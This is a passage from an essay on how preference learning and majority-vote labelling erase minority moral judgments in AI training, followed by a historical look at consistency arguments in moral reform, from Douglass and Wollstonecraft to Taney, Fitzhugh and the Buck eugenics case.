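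This assumes the two groups would agree if they knew the same facts, which researchers could check by telling the 80 about the custom. If the 80 then accept the act in those villages, the two groups never disagreed. If they still condemn it, the groups disagree about whether custom can make taking the wood permissible. A model could still match every verdict if the data recorded who was judging, but it would only be predicting what each group thinks.

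Researchers have tried to supply missing circumstances. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a system that takes a situation such as "lie to my friend" and generates the question whose answer is most likely to change the verdict. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) introduces a dataset of 1.2 million circumstances and explanations for 115,000 actions. Language models wrote these circumstances, starting from text generated by GPT-3, so the dataset probably covers common excuses better than customs found in only a few villages.

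### How averaging happens

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information "hidden context" when it affects people's choices but the model doesn't receive it. The custom is one example, and the identity of the person judging is another. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users have high incomes, most of the feedback is against showing it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

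Suppose that seeing the information is worth ten units to a low-income student and costs a high-income student one unit of inconvenience. Showing it is then better on average:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units

But a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda scores, which depend on how often people choose an option and not on how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Asking people how much they care would provide the missing information, but it would also reward exaggeration, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

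Many developers combine annotators' labels by majority vote before training a model. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that this can create contradictions that no individual holds. In one of their datasets, 18 annotators labelled posts as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post. Suppose ten of the 18 always consider a certain phrase hateful and the other eight never do. The majority in a random group of three would call it hateful 59% of the time, so two posts containing the phrase would get opposite labels about 48% of the time. The voting alone would create these inconsistencies in the model's training data.

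Davani and colleagues instead trained a network with a separate output for each annotator and shared layers underneath. On seven tasks, it predicted the majority vote as well as or better than a network trained on the majority labels. It also better predicted where annotators would disagree. The experiments used BERT, which is now very old, but the problem with voting doesn't depend on the model.

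Who is in the minority depends on whom the developers hire to label the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that majority votes typically default to a Western, white and male perspective.

### Rare cases

Even if the data record the firewood custom, they may contain only one case where it applies. A learner may have to memorise such a case's label to do well. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated the cost of not doing so when the rest of the data don't reveal the label. In the simplest version of the model,

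average error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (average number of single examples not fitted)

where a single example is the only case of its kind in the data, and τ depends on how the frequencies of the different kinds are distributed. In one example with 50,000 training cases, about 17% of the cases are the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them makes about seven percentage points more errors than the best possible learner. Those extra errors fall on the rare kinds of case.

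*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the argument depends on a low rate of wrong labels. Such a low rate is doubtful for moral verdicts, given how often people changed their answers to the same kidney case. Suppose a custom makes taking firewood acceptable in 5% of cases and the data don't record it. If people err on 1% of cases, 84% of the verdicts that accept the act are right. If they err on 10%, 32% are. In the second case, a learner that memorised every dissenting verdict would store about two errors for each real exception.

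Experiments on compression have found a similar mixture. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers by setting many of their parameters to zero. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy fell much more for some classes, and for 637 of the 1,000 classes the change differed significantly from the average change.

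Hooker and colleagues then asked people to examine some of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers. People considered the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of other images. They also found several objects in 59% of them, compared with 40% of other images, so more than one label could have been reasonable. Pruning therefore affected a mixture of rare cases, ambiguous cases and mistakes, and the overall accuracy couldn't show how many of each there were.

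These are old results about images, and results for language models don't closely match them. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three language models in 11 ways. The models often lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known facts than on rare ones, although they had started with much higher accuracy on the well-known facts. Average scores for social bias could also stay stable while stereotypes about different groups became stronger or weaker.

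### What language models leave out

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models' verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The models, which are now old, came close to the human split only when most people agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. A model that always gave the same verdict would be off by 50 points on an evenly split dilemma. Even the best models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

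The reasons in the models' responses were also less varied. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their responses, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. One person would also mention fewer values than a crowd, so the narrowness matters mainly because a single model can advise millions of people.

More recent work has found similar uniformity. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The scores hardly varied across six dilemmas. Every model had an intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency, above 0.90, while the figure for people is typically well below 0.60. So the models reason in much the same style about different cases, though their verdicts could still depend on the details.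 *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed with one another more than human annotators did about the moral grounds for a verdict, but their choices only partly matched people's.

Developers usually ask people to choose between answers written by models, so a view missing from those answers is lost before anyone votes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the English answers of 21 models. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one that reflected traditional values.

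The models could produce such answers when asked. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Training on comparisons between these more varied answers also helped models learn preferences that differ between people.

The evidence for uniformity is weaker in some other areas. In 2025, Jiang and others claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", and reported that the models' metaphors for time fell into two groups. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Four fifths of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained many different metaphors. Nobody had collected human answers, so it is unclear how much less varied the models' answers are than people's. Here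 too, a different prompt made the models' answers more varied.

### A coherent set of verdicts for each group

If one model can't represent everyone, a developer could look for coherence within each group. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) did this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, using Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. For a group such as Brazilians or Republicans, they used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find a coherent set of answers to survey questions. The chat version of the model then used these answers as examples when predicting the group's answers to new questions.

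The table compares ICM's labels with human ones. The first three rows show percentage accuracy, and the last shows a score out of five assigned by another language model.

| Task | ICM labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions in 13 countries | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Opinions of US political groups | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Preferred style of reply | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| Written answers for US political groups | 4.29 | 4.44 |

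Without any examples, accuracy on the two opinion surveys was 63.9% and 69.5%. On average, the model did about as well with ICM's labels as with human ones, even though some of ICM's labels were wrong. Smaller models usually got only part of the benefit from ICM's labels that they got from human ones. For the smallest, OLMo-3 7B, ICM's examples made performance worse on three of the four tasks.

To separate coherence from accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed some of ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping their overall accuracy within half a percentage point. They report that the coherent examples did roughly eight points better on both opinion surveys, but their detailed results for the 13 countries show a smaller gap, 71.7% versus 67.0%. The direction of the effect seems reliable, because the coherent examples did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and task.

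This is fairly direct evidence that coherence can help a model predict opinions. Coherent examples plausibly help because they all point to one outlook the model already associates with the group, while scattered errors obscure it. That outlook may include the group's prejudices.

The gains were also uneven. Turkey and Jordan benefited substantially, but Nigeria, Russia and American political independents showed no significant gain over using no examples, and Brazil's accuracy fell. The model may have learned too little about some countries from its training text. For independents, the reason may instead be that they don't share an outlook for the search to find.

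Mahbub and colleagues then added human answers for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries where ICM had done worst. For each country, they took the four questions on which ICM was least confident, fixed their labels to the human answers and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33%. They describe this as a gain of more than thirty points from a start of roughly 50%, but the final accuracy was 70%, so the increase was probably relative, from about 53%. With four randomly chosen questions, accuracy for Nigeria reached only 42%.

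In all three countries, accuracy rose while coherence fell. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that a set of values is valid because the values are consistent with each other, not because they give the correct answer to each question. The result for Nigeria is hard to reconcile with that, because ICM's labels became more accurate when the model had to accept answers that fitted its other labels less well.

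In all these surveys, the correct label was the group's most common answer. If 55% of Nigerians answer yes to a question and 45% answer no, a model that always predicts yes is scored as fully correct. The method replaces one majority vote for everyone with one for each country, so minority judgments within a country still disappear.

### Three ways to keep disagreement

Giving each perspective its own model requires someone to decide what counts as a perspective. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, so the groups come from their verdicts. But smaller groups provide less data. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, also point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence. If each person had their own model, no one's judgments would disappear, but they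 also wouldn't correct anyone else's.

Models of individual people also tend to work worst for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models designed to preserve each annotator's perspective and found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more verdicts from the 20 villagers might not be enough to predict their judgments well.

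*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person using the system choose whose views count. The system predicts how each annotator would label a new comment and takes a verdict from a "jury" with a chosen composition, such as six men and six women. In a test, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries that changed 14% of the decisions about which comments were toxic. This result doesn't show that the new decisions were better, but the method makes the choice of whose views count visible. For firewood, a developer could fill the jury with people who live where the act took place.

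Another option is to report a distribution, such as "80% condemn this and 20% accept it". This shows the size of the minority but not its reasons. It also misleads about any particular place, because nearly everyone in the villages with the custom accepts the act and nearly everyone elsewhere condemns it. A model can even get the overall distribution right while being wrong about every group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, while the model predicts the reverse. The actual and predicted totals are both 50%, so the model matches the overall distribution exactly.

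The third option is to ask people about the cases where the model is least sure, as Mahbub and colleagues did. This takes little effort, and the answers can reveal a missing circumstance if people also give their reasons. But the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to where a small minority has been outvoted. If only two of the 100 people had known about the firewood custom, the model would have condemned the act with 98% confidence, and the case would not have been chosen for questioning.

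### When the minority is wrong

Some minority verdicts are mistakes, and a model that preserves every minority verdict can't correct them. If 100 people independently judge the same case and each has a 90% chance of being right, about ten will get it wrong. Preserving those ten verdicts as a separate perspective would mean treating random errors as a shared moral view.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates errors from reasonable disagreement. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later assessed the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepts their explanation for it. A developer could use the same procedure for moral verdicts. Someone who had misread "neighbour's land" as "common land" would withdraw their verdict, while a villager who cited the custom would stand by it.

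This test wouldn't catch a sincere prejudice. Suppose the 20 villagers also think it acceptable to keep one caste away from the village well, and again cite custom. They would stand by that explanation too. A model that recorded the custom could predict both verdicts perfectly. But although the custom gives people permission to take the wood, nobody has to accept that it gives them a right to deny others water. To treat the two verdicts differently, the developer needs a view about which circumstances can justify an act, and the people excluded from the well should have a say in that view.

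## What did consistency arguments achieve in moral reform?

Frederick Douglass argued that his audience's treatment of enslaved people contradicted a principle it already held, and Mary Wollstonecraft argued the same about her audience's treatment of women. Most people now agree that the treatment should have changed to fit the principle. Few moral questions are as settled, so these cases give some idea of how well a demand for consistency identifies the mistaken judgment.

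### Douglass and the Declaration

Douglass escaped from slavery and became one of its most famous critics. On July 5, 1852, he spoke to a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York, the day after the country had celebrated the Declaration of Independence. Douglass, in *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, asks whether he has to prove that people are entitled to liberty, and answers that his listeners have already declared it. His argument is short:

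1. Every man is entitled to liberty.
2. An enslaved man is a man.
3. So an enslaved man is entitled to liberty.

The first premise comes from the Declaration, and Douglass supported the second with the slave states' own laws. By his count, Virginia punished 72 crimes with death if a Black man committed them, but only two of those if a white man did. Southern states also punished people for teaching slaves to read or write. Nobody makes such laws about cattle, so the legislators must have thought that slaves could reason and answer for their actions.

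Douglass also pointed out two conflicting verdicts. The United States treated the foreign slave trade as piracy and kept naval ships off Africa to stop it. Yet Americans regarded domestic slave traders as honourable, although these men sold perhaps a million people from one state to another between 1790 and 1860.

Frederick Douglass didn't expect the contradictions he pointed out to persuade anyone by themselves. He said that everyone already knew slavery would be wrong for them, and that the occasion called for "scorching irony, not convincing argument". If he was right, his listeners already accepted all the premises they needed but lacked a reason to act on them.

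### Consistent defences of slavery

Three claims can't all be true: all men are entitled to liberty, "all men" includes Black people, and slavery is permissible. Douglass resolved the conflict by rejecting slavery, but five years later Chief Justice Roger Taney resolved it by denying that "all men" included Black people.

Dred Scott was a slave who sued for his freedom after living in places where slavery was illegal. In the Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Taney conceded that the Declaration's words would seem to cover the whole human family. He then argued that they didn't:

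1. If the words covered Black people, the founders' conduct flagrantly contradicted their principles.
2. The founders were incapable of such a contradiction.
3. So the words did not cover Black people.

This is also a consistency argument, and it is valid. Taney used the conflict that Douglass had complained about as evidence of what the principle meant. He said that it was not the court's role to decide whether slavery was just, so formally the opinion concerned only the founders' intentions. But anyone who wanted to keep both slavery and the Declaration could adopt his reading as a moral position.

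Taney's second premise is implausible, because people often act against their principles. He supported it by claiming that white people's belief in Black inferiority was "fixed and universal" when the founders wrote. Abraham Lincoln replied in his *Speech on the Dred Scott Decision* by quoting a dissenting judge, who had found that Black people in at least five states could vote on whether to adopt the Constitution. This evidence counts against Taney's historical claim, but it doesn't show that the position he described was inconsistent.

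George Fitzhugh, a Virginian, rejected the first claim. Thomas Jefferson had written that most people were not born with saddles on their backs for a favoured few to ride. Fitzhugh answered in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that some people were, and that "the riding does them good". Earlier Southerners had struggled to explain why slaves should be an exception to the Declaration. Fitzhugh didn't need an exception, because he thought the Declaration was false, and he was willing to defend slavery regardless of race. His position is monstrous, like that of Street's Caligula, but it is simpler than Taney's and at least as coherent.

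Other defenders of slavery accepted that slaves were human. The treatise *Liberty and Slavery* lists the argument from the Declaration as the abolitionists' seventeenth fallacy. It grants that a slave is a man with rights, but only the rights that God's law recognises, and it holds that this law allows slavery. Douglass could therefore have proved his second premise to someone who held this view without changing their mind about slavery.

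### Wollstonecraft on the rights of man

Wollstonecraft dedicated her 1792 book to Talleyrand, a French statesman. He had admitted that abstract principles could not explain why one half of the human race excluded the other half from government. France had recently proclaimed the rights of man, but its new constitution gave women no political rights. Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, objects by what she calls "a parity of reasoning":

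1. Men are entitled to civil and political rights because they have reason and can judge what will make them happy.
2. Women have reason too.
3. So women are entitled to the same rights.

Wollstonecraft told Talleyrand that he could escape the conclusion by proving that women lack reason. He could also have appealed to prescription, the idea that long custom makes an arrangement legitimate. But she pointed out that people in England used prescription to oppose the rights of man. If custom justified excluding women, it also justified keeping the king. Edmund Burke, another of her targets, defended inherited custom against abstract rights in general, so this charge of inconsistency would not have troubled him.

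Much of the available evidence seemed to support the claim that women reasoned badly. Wollstonecraft agreed that many women neglected their minds, but blamed their upbringing. Almost no women in 1792 had the education that men had, so observing their behaviour could not show whether they lacked ability or only education. Unequal education had produced the evidence used to defend it. To find out who was right, a society had to educate women and observe the results. French women gained the vote only in 1944, so a public contradiction lasted for more than 150 years.

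### The argument from marginal cases

In the same year, Thomas Taylor published a parody of Wollstonecraft that extended her reasoning to animal rights, a consequence he meant to be absurd. Jeremy Bentham had already made a similar argument seriously in 1789. He wrote that if skin colour is no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, people may one day see that the number of legs is no reason either. He considered drawing the line at reason or speech, but observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby, and drew it at the capacity to suffer instead.

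Philosophers now call a later version, which Peter Singer made famous, the argument from marginal cases:

1. It is wrong to make any human suffer for minor benefits to others, whatever the human's mental abilities.
2. Some humans, such as young infants, have mental abilities no greater than those of some animals.
3. No other difference between these humans and those animals justifies treating them differently.
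4. So it is wrong to make those animals suffer for minor benefits to others.

Most people who reject the conclusion deny the third premise, saying that being human matters in itself or that infants matter because of what they will become. But someone certain that people may use animals in this way could instead reject the first premise and conclude that people may sometimes use infants this way too. That view is consistent, but almost everyone rightly finds it abhorrent. They reject it because they are far more confident that infants deserve protection than that animals don't.

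Singer gives animals' suffering much more weight than most people do, but he gives newborns less protection, holding that killing one is not as wrong as killing an older person. Bentham opposed tormenting animals but thought people could eat them, because animals don't dread death in advance and a slaughterhouse can kill them faster than nature does. So two philosophers who agree that suffering is what matters can still settle the conflict differently. Since people still disagree about animals, this case can't show whether consistency leads to the right answer.

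### What changed people's minds?

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give consistency the largest role. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) sets out and criticises their theory. In this theory, people sometimes notice that they judge two cases differently even though they see no relevant difference between them. They dislike this and tend to revise whichever judgment seems less tenable. This produces progress only if they first have accurate beliefs about what members of a group are like, such as that women can excel in high-status jobs, or about how others treat that group, such as that animals on factory farms suffer badly.

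Even in this theory, therefore, consistency arguments depend heavily on facts, which show people that two cases are alike and can also show which verdict is less tenable.

Kumar and Campbell's evidence that consistency reasoning changes minds comes from three papers on order effects in trolley cases, including two by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. Rehren and Blunden point out that none of these studies were designed to test consistency reasoning, and that their results could have other explanations. In the 2012 study, reading the case of pushing someone before the case of flipping a switch moved ratings of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale, a tiny change compared with going from accepting slavery to condemning it. Small changes could add up, but only if people reason about an issue repeatedly and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden found no research that measures whether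 either happens in everyday moral reasoning. In Horne and colleagues' transplant experiment, the change did persist, but they followed it for only about six hours.

Kumar and Campbell also offer historical evidence about slavery, racism, homophobia, the treatment of animals and the position of women. In several of these cases, people gained access to better information while moral opinion was improving. Access doesn't guarantee knowledge, however. Rehren and Blunden note that people's average scientific knowledge has hardly changed in three decades, although the internet has made far more scientific information available.

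Even if people did learn the facts, national trends can't show that the facts changed their moral beliefs. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people learn how badly slaves are treated, and that 300 of the 1,000 turn against slavery. If these are the same 300 people, reasoning may explain the change. If the two groups don't overlap, everyone who learned the facts kept their old moral beliefs. National surveys would show the same two increases either way.

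Researchers would also have to show that the factual beliefs changed first. People may lose a prejudice and only then seek out members of the other group and learn about them. A third factor, such as rising incomes or pressure to conform, could also have changed both kinds of belief. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress directly, by changing enough individual minds. They leave open an indirect route, in which an argument persuades a few people and their view then spreads through law, prestige or conformity. I find the indirect route more plausible for Douglass and Wollstonecraft, but the argument is then only part of the explanation.

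Michele Moody-Adams emphasises how reformers reinterpret values that people already hold. On this view, abolitionists didn't need a new principle, because the one Americans already held condemned slavery when properly understood. Douglass's speech supports this view. He called the Constitution "a glorious liberty document" if interpreted as it should be, and challenged his audience to find a single pro-slavery clause in it. But Taney interpreted the same documents differently, so a theory of reinterpretation also has to explain why one interpretation won. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams looks for part of the answer in social movements, from abolitionism to Black Lives Matter, which she regards as sources of moral inquiry as well as political change.

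Elizabeth Anderson is much more sceptical about argument. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God, and they asked slavery's defenders to imagine changing places with a slave. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) argues that these appeals largely failed because the two sides disagreed about how the principles applied to the world they lived in. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, since many of them shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents. She attributes the failure to the way power over others biases moral judgment.

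This is strong evidence that arguments did little to move committed defenders of slavery, who also had a lot to lose. It is weaker evidence about undecided people. Reformers could win the civil war that ended American slavery without persuading slaveholders, but they needed the support of many other people.

Instead of pure argument, Anderson recommends an approach closer to science. According to the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), it relies on techniques for removing bias and on "experiments in living", in which people try out a new way of organising society and learn from the result. Social movements matter in this account because they let people without power challenge those who have it. Experiments in living can supply the information Wollstonecraft needed, since only a society that educates women can find out what educated women do.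 But people can disagree about what an experiment has shown. Fitzhugh described the free societies of France and the northern United States as a failed experiment in liberty and equality.

Kwame Anthony Appiah credits honour with ending duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and the Atlantic slave trade. He noted that the main arguments against these practices had been familiar long before people gave them up. In his account, people gave them up when the practices came to bring shame on those who defended them. Sauer, in *Trust the Process*, classes this as a theory of prestige struggles, alongside theories that credit scientific discoveries or the evolution of institutions.

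Appiah's point about timing is good: an argument that was available for centuries can't by itself explain why a practice ended when it did, though it could still have been a necessary part of the cause. Douglass also used shame, telling his audience that slavery made their country's name a byword "to a mocking earth". But honour can also protect a practice, as when Taney appealed to the founders' honour in denying that they could have contradicted themselves.

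All the rival accounts depend on historical cases, so Rehren and Blunden's questions about timing and common causes apply to them too. For example, shame could have followed a change in moral opinion instead of causing it. More than one account can be true, since the same movement can publicise testimony, change what people find shameful and make a practice expensive to continue. The accounts are also compatible with consistency arguments having exposed real conflicts. But those arguments didn't settle which side of a conflict should change, and on each account something else did, whether new facts, protest by the people affected or a loss of prestige.

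### Forgotten consistency arguments

This history is also biased in favour of consistency arguments, because people remember the ones made for reforms they now admire. Suppose reformers make consistency arguments for 20 causes, ten good and ten bad, and win four of each. Someone who studies only the admired reforms will find four successes and no harm, although the arguments were no better than chance at picking good causes. Winning can also affect which causes people admire, since children usually learn that their society's past reforms were right.

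A modern history textbook calls Fitzhugh's book one of the most consistent and sophisticated defences of slavery, yet nobody cites it to show the power of consistent thinking.

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, provides another. Its supporters considered themselves reformers, and they often argued from practices that people already accepted. In 1927, in the case of Carrie Buck, the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it judged mentally unfit. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the court's reasons, which included this argument:

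1. The state may require its best citizens to give their lives for the public good.
2. Sterilisation is a smaller sacrifice than death.
3. So the state may require it of people who are a burden on the public.

Holmes added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation. His argument has much the same form as Wollstonecraft's. Both writers start from something their audience accepts and ask why a similar case should be treated differently.

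A critic could restore consistency by rejecting conscription too, or could look for a relevant difference between sterilization and the measures Holmes compared it to. Vaccination, for example, also protects the person who receives it and leaves them able to have children. The case also rested on factual errors, since historians later found no good evidence that Buck or her daughter was intellectually disabled. Correcting those errors would have saved Buck from sterilization, but it would not have answered Holmes's argument for sterilizing someone who really was disabled. To answer that, people had to give more weight to an individual's right to have children.

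A study of whether consistency arguments tend to favour the better side would have to start with all the arguments people made in some period, including those that lost and those that won support for causes now condemned. No such study appears to exist. Theories that credit social movements with moral reform have the same problem, because movements can be reactionary and can fail, as the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* points out.

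### A model trained in 1857

If a developer in 1857 could have trained a model on Americans' published moral verdicts, most of the data would have come from white people. Laws against teaching slaves to read or write would have kept nearly all of the people with the best evidence about slavery from contributing. The model would have learned from a few writers such as Douglass, but they would have been greatly outnumbered, and a learner tends to follow the more common of two consistent patterns.

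Pressure towards a short description would probably have favoured Taney's solution. The file would have contained many verdicts that supported equality among white men and many that accepted slavery. "All men are entitled to liberty, except Black men" fits both sets. In the kidney example, a handful of verdicts was enough to justify an exception, and this file would have held thousands. Fitzhugh's and Douglass's rules are shorter, but each would have misclassified a large share of the verdicts.

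The model could still have been useful if a developer had fitted a rule without the exception. Nearly every verdict in favour of slavery would then have shown up as a misfit, and reviewers would have had to explain why. Whether this led to a better answer would have depended on who the reviewers were and what they were allowed to hear. Douglass described a biased form of review under the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850. The testimony of a person claimed as an escaped slave did not count, and the judge received ten dollars for sending that person into slavery and five for letting them go.
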